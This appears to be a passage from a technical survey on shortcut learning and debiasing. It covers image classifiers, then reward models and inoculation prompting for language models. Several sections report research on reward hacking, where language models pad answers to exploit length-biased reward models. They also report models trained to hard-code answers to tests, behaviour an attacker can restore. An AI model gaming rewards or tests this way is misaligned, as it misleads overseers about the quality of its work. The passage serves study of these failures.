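Some newer methods still use biased models. D2CP uses one to find shortcuts and adds groups inferred by XRM. Without those groups, its worst-group accuracy fell from 90.8% to 83.3% on Waterbirds and from 91.8% to 88.7% on CelebA.

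### What data alone cannot identify

Tuning without group labels has a more basic limit. The theorem of Puli et al. implies that the data alone can't show which feature is the right one. Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this with four versions of a coloured-digit task. In each version, the label is related to both shape and colour, but only one of these relationships stays the same in the test data. The other nearly reverses, so the feature involved matches the label only 10% of the time.

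| How often each feature matches the label in training | Feature that stays reliable | Ordinary training | XRM with group DRO | Using only the reliable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% | 75% |

The first two rows have the same pooled training data, as do the last two. XRM helps when shape is the reliable feature and hurts when colour is, because it treats the easier feature as the shortcut. A validation set drawn from the same data can't show which situation applies.

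According to Pezeshki and colleagues, inferred groups are useful only if an example's group gives no further information about its label once the reliable feature is known. But nobody can check this condition without knowing the reliable feature, which is what the method is supposed to find.

Every method therefore adds an assumption or some outside knowledge.

| Approach | How it identifies the shortcut |
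|---|---|
| Restricted or corrupted input | A person knows roughly where it is |
| Group DRO and term swapping | A person annotates it or lists its words |
| Learning from Failure, JTT and XRM | It is easier to learn than the task |
| uLA | A linear classifier on pretrained features relies on it |
| Tuning by worst-class accuracy | Exceptions are common enough in the validation set to lower a class's accuracy |
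| CFKD | A teacher recognises changes that leave the correct label the same |

The third assumption works on many benchmarks because easier features are often shortcuts. But for a task such as sorting fruit by ripeness, an easy feature like colour may be what the classifier should use.

### Several shortcuts at once

Most of these experiments involve a single known shortcut. With two shortcuts, reducing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on the other. Suppose a classifier distinguishes city cars from country cars, and both the background and a nearby object predict the label. If the model already gives the correct label 95% probability from the background, the gradient at that label's logit is only 0.05, so training teaches it little about the object. If engineers then balance the backgrounds, a new model starts with a probability of about 50% and a gradient of 0.5. Using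 the object may now be the easiest way to reduce the loss.

Balancing can also strengthen the second correlation in the data itself. Suppose the object matches the label in 80% of 900 pictures with the usual background and in 95% of 100 pictures with the unusual one. Overall, it matches in 81.5% of the pictures, but giving the two backgrounds equal total weight raises this to 87.5%.

A validation set annotated only for background would not reveal the problem. If the object matched the label 90% of the time on every background, a model that used only the object would score 90% in every group.

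Annotating every shortcut is possible in principle, but the number of groups grows quickly. With two labels and s shortcuts that each have two values, there are 2^(s+1) groups, or 2,048 for ten shortcuts. If a second, independent shortcut held for 95% of the images in Waterbirds, only about three of the 56 waterbirds on land backgrounds would be exceptions to both. Delzer and Bender point out that small groups are a particular problem for deep feature reweighting, because the size of its smallest group determines the size of all the others.

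Some combinations will be missing from the training data, and weighting can't help a group with no examples. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this case with photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects. The task was to name the shape, but each shape appeared in only some of six colours during training. The test set contained every combination of shape and colour equally often.

| Colours per shape in training | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
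|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test combinations seen in training | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Ordinary training | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| JTT | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

The accuracy of the first three methods was close to the share of combinations they had seen, as if they recognised those and failed on nearly all the others. Real group labels didn't help group DRO. uLA did much better, but Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute its gain to self-supervised pretraining. uLA's biased model did not identify colour well, and there was a large gap between uLA and a version that used the real colour labels.

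## Use in reward models and language models

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they train on human preferences. They ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better, and use these judgements to train a reward model, whose scores are meant to predict which answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to write answers with high scores. If the reward model relies on a shortcut, the language model can learn to exploit it.

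### How length becomes a shortcut

Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x. The reward model's probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer people preferred, so a reward model is in effect a classifier of pairs of answers.

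People often prefer the longer answer, sometimes because it contains more and sometimes only because it looks thorough. A reward model could therefore learn to use length as a shortcut, and could do the same with a confident tone. In the test data that Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs. Length is a much weaker predictor here than the background is in Waterbirds, but reward models still seem to pick it up. One based on the language model Qwen2.5-7B correctly ranked 80.7% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and 56.9% of pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. For one based on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, so it did worse than guessing when people preferred the shorter answer.

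The shortcut does more damage here than in an ordinary classifier, because the language model produces the inputs that the reward model scores. Training typically maximises

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π is the language model, π₀ is the same model before this stage, and β sets a penalty for drifting away from it. If padding raises the score whatever it says, padding is an easy way to improve. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a model to summarise posts with β = 0.05 and with no penalty. Without the penalty, the summaries were over four times as long, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones in 58% of comparisons. Exploiting a flawed score in this way is called reward hacking.

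### A product of experts for reward models

Shen and colleagues train two reward models together as a product of experts. For a pair of answers, multiplying the two models' probabilities amounts to adding their score differences. Suppose the biased model gives the longer answer a 2-point lead and the main model doesn't yet prefer either answer. The gradient on the main model's score difference has size 0.12 if people preferred the longer answer and 0.88 if they preferred the shorter one. In ordinary training, it would be 0.5 in both cases.

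Nobody tells the biased model to use length. Shen and colleagues instead make it hard for the model to learn anything subtler:

- It has 560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the main model.
- It has a higher learning rate, which they expect to favour coarse patterns.
- They add random noise to its word vectors, which obscures the meaning of an answer but not its length.

The biased model is discarded before the language model is trained. The language model was Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the average length of answers to prompts from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

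| Reward model used for training | Average answer length |
|---|---|
| None | 513 |
| Ordinary reward model | 689 |
| Biased model alone | 684 |
| Main model from the product of experts | 586 |

Debiasing removed about 60% of the increase in length. When human judges compared the debiased answers with those from ordinary training, the debiased answers won 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, though the judges saw only a limited number of answers.

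The reward model itself changed less. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for one base model and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca. Shen et al. acknowledge that their method may not completely remove the bias.

The size of the biased model matters, as it did for Sanh et al. In one test, the biased models' accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 56.4% with 560 million parameters to 66.7% with 7.1 billion. Always choosing the longer answer would be right about 58% of the time on Zhao et al.'s similar test data. The largest biased model had therefore probably learned much besides length, and the main model would then be discouraged from learning those things too.

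### Modelling the length bias directly

Since length is easy to measure, later methods mostly estimate its effect directly. The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind that subtracts 0.001 points per character, so 600 extra characters lower an answer's score by 0.6 points. Another baseline in the same paper, locally weighted regression, estimates the expected score at each length from answers of similar length and subtracts it. An answer then scores well only if it beats others of about the same length. Neither correction requires retraining the reward model.

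Zhao and colleagues go further and change the reward model itself. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages.

1. Train a reward model in the ordinary way, so that it acquires the length bias.
2. Train a small network to predict this model's scores from answer length alone.
3. Continue training the reward model on the human preferences, with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Switch between training the two models every eight steps.

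The second stage makes a biased model by restricting its input, as with the hypothesis-only model. The third stage penalises dependence on the biased model's predictions, as ReBias does, rather than subtracting them.

The table shows results with Qwen2.5-7B. ODIN is an earlier method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. For the last two columns, a language model wrote eight answers to each prompt and the reward model picked one. The win rate compares these picked answers with answers from the same language model without this selection. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and the win rate is corrected for its preference for longer answers.

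| | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter | All pairs | Win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 68.3% | 638 |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 69.2% | 620 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 71.4% | 512 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 72.6% | 543 |

FiMi-RM cut the accuracy gap between the two kinds of pair from 24 points to 8, with almost no change in overall accuracy. The fixed penalty did little, perhaps because the bias isn't linear. In the fitted curve, scores rose steadily up to about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and then levelled off, whereas a fixed penalty keeps growing with length.

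Zhao and colleagues question whether the correlation between reward and length should be zero. People sometimes want a detailed answer, and some prompts ask for one. In those cases, a reward model that ignored length completely would misjudge what they want.

*IR³* (2026) extends the idea to features that are harder to measure. It splits a reward into a clean part and a part that comes from features associated with reward hacking. One of its four remedies optimises only the clean part. Another also subtracts the hacking part, so an answer with these features loses points even if it is otherwise good. Subtracting it is a stronger correction than a product of experts is meant to make, and could penalise legitimate uses of the same features.

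### Surface patterns in a reward-model benchmark

Preference data can contain many shortcuts besides length. Ravuru and Srivastava used UNMASK's discovery and statistical stages to look for them in RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark with six subsets. The table shows some of the patterns they found. The last column is calculated from their published odds ratios.

| Subset | Feature of the answer | Outcome | Share with the feature | Share without it |
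|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 81% | 41% |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 89% | 24% |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Section headings | Chosen | 47% | 24% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 84% | 72% |

Ravuru and Srivastava connect the length patterns with the known bias of reward models, but the two go in opposite directions. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long answers, while this benchmark tends to label them as worse. A reward model that penalised long answers for no good reason could therefore do well on the benchmark.

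Some of the patterns may be legitimate. An apology often comes with a refusal, which is the right response to many prompts in the safety subset. Others are accidents of the questions, such as the names of the Hogwarts houses in Harry Potter, which predicted the chosen answer in the Ties subset. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate rules passed the statistical test.

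In this case study, Ravuru and Srivastava examined only the data. They didn't test whether any reward model uses these patterns or try to debias one. Their rules could be used as inputs to a biased reward model, as they were for the biased model in natural language inference.

### Inoculation prompting

Because language models can follow instructions, developers have another remedy, called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English when they left that instruction out, but still often used capitals.

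Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the method independently and applied it to a shortcut. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower one. The test data reversed this correlation. When they told the model in the training prompts that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment, it recovered most of the accuracy it otherwise lost. Naming a different category, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse. Because of the reversal, a model that over-corrected would also have scored well on the test.

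#### Why it works

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. Wichers and colleagues offer a rough formula for this. Let T_data be how strongly the training data show a behaviour, and T_instr how strongly the untrained model shows it when instructed to. Training with the instruction then changes the behaviour in normal use by about

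k × (T_data − T_instr),

where k measures how well the effects of training carry over to prompts without the instruction.

Suppose a model cheats on 5% of programming tasks, and on 80% when told to, and all the training examples show cheating. With k = 1, ordinary training raises the rate by 95 points and inoculated training raises it by 20. In small experiments on writing style, k was close to 1. The formula also implies that the best instructions are those that most strongly produce the behaviour before training. An instruction's effect on the untrained model correlated with its success in training at 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and at between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other settings.

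#### Comparison with a biased model

The instruction serves the same purpose as the biased model in a product of experts. With the instruction, the language model already predicts the unwanted behaviour, so little gradient remains to teach it. After training, developers remove the part that accounted for the shortcut, either the instruction or the biased model.

Unlike debiasing with a biased model, inoculation needs no second model, but somebody has to know the shortcut and describe it in words the model understands. It worked on the restaurant reviews without any bias-conflicting examples, probably because Llama had already learned to judge sentiment.

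Inoculation also leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model, and a similar instruction can bring it back. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, measured this by training Qwen3.6-27B on programming solutions that hard-code the answers to the tests. They used a stratified version of inoculation, which mixes in clean examples without the instruction. They also tried replacing the English instruction with a new token that they trained, then removed from the finished model so that users couldn't type it.

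| | Hard-coding, not requested | Hard-coding, requested | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 31.5% | – |
| Training without inoculation | 96.3% | 96.1% | – |
| Stratified inoculation in English | 4.9% | 75.6% | 65.4% |
| Inoculation with a removable token | 4.4% | 29.7% | 65.1% |

Both versions nearly eliminated unrequested hard-coding, though the clean examples probably contributed. With the English instruction, users could still get the behaviour by asking for it. The removable token prevented this for Qwen, and removing the token resembles discarding the biased model. But Africa and Holmes found that the behaviour was hidden rather than deleted. In related tests on harmful advice with another model, Gemma-4-31B, an attacker with access to the model's parameters could restore much of the behaviour.

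#### Side effects and use

Inoculation can also suppress wanted behaviour. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both playful and empathetic, inoculating against playfulness also kept it from learning empathy. The model's playful answers were already more empathetic before this training, so the instruction to be playful also encouraged empathy. A similar problem arises when removing a shortcut that shares a direction with the target.

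Part of the effect may also come from training with a fixed prompt, regardless of what the prompt means. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports that what the model learns, including the wanted behaviour, can become tied to any fixed prompt used in training. Varying the wording of the instruction across examples reduces this. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* found that adding clean examples without the instruction lowered the unwanted behaviour and preserved more of the wanted behaviour.

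Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Do large pretrained models still need debiasing?

A comparison of BERT with the more heavily pretrained RoBERTa suggests that more pretraining weakens some shortcuts. The table gives Ravuru and Srivastava's results on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule is wrong. The biased model in the product of experts used UNMASK's rules.

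| | Any order | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3% | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4% | 36.4% | 52.0% |

Ordinarily trained RoBERTa did better than debiased BERT on every kind of pair, but it still failed on most pairs of the two harder kinds. Debiasing helped RoBERTa less than it helped BERT. JTT raised BERT's overall accuracy on HANS by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0.

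Pretraining didn't help with classifying toxic comments, probably because a model learns a lot about grammar from internet text, but that text also repeats the association between identity terms and abuse. After ordinary training on CivilComments, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, about 3 points below BERT's. Retraining RoBERTa's last layer on balanced groups raised this to 72.1%, while a product of experts reached 64.9%.

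Both models are small by current standards, but much larger ones also learn shortcuts when the fine-tuning data contain them. The reward models that favoured long answers had 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the model that learned the ambiance shortcut had 8 billion. Qwen3-VL's errors on Waterbirds suggest that vision-language models have a similar problem.

When developers know which shortcut a large model takes, they have easier remedies than training a biased model. They can describe the shortcut in an instruction, measure it and correct the score, or retrain only the last layer. A biased model is more useful when nobody knows what the shortcut is. In D2CP, for example, Zhao, He and colleagues use one to find the shortcut, then debias a large pretrained vision model by tuning at most 0.22% of its parameters.
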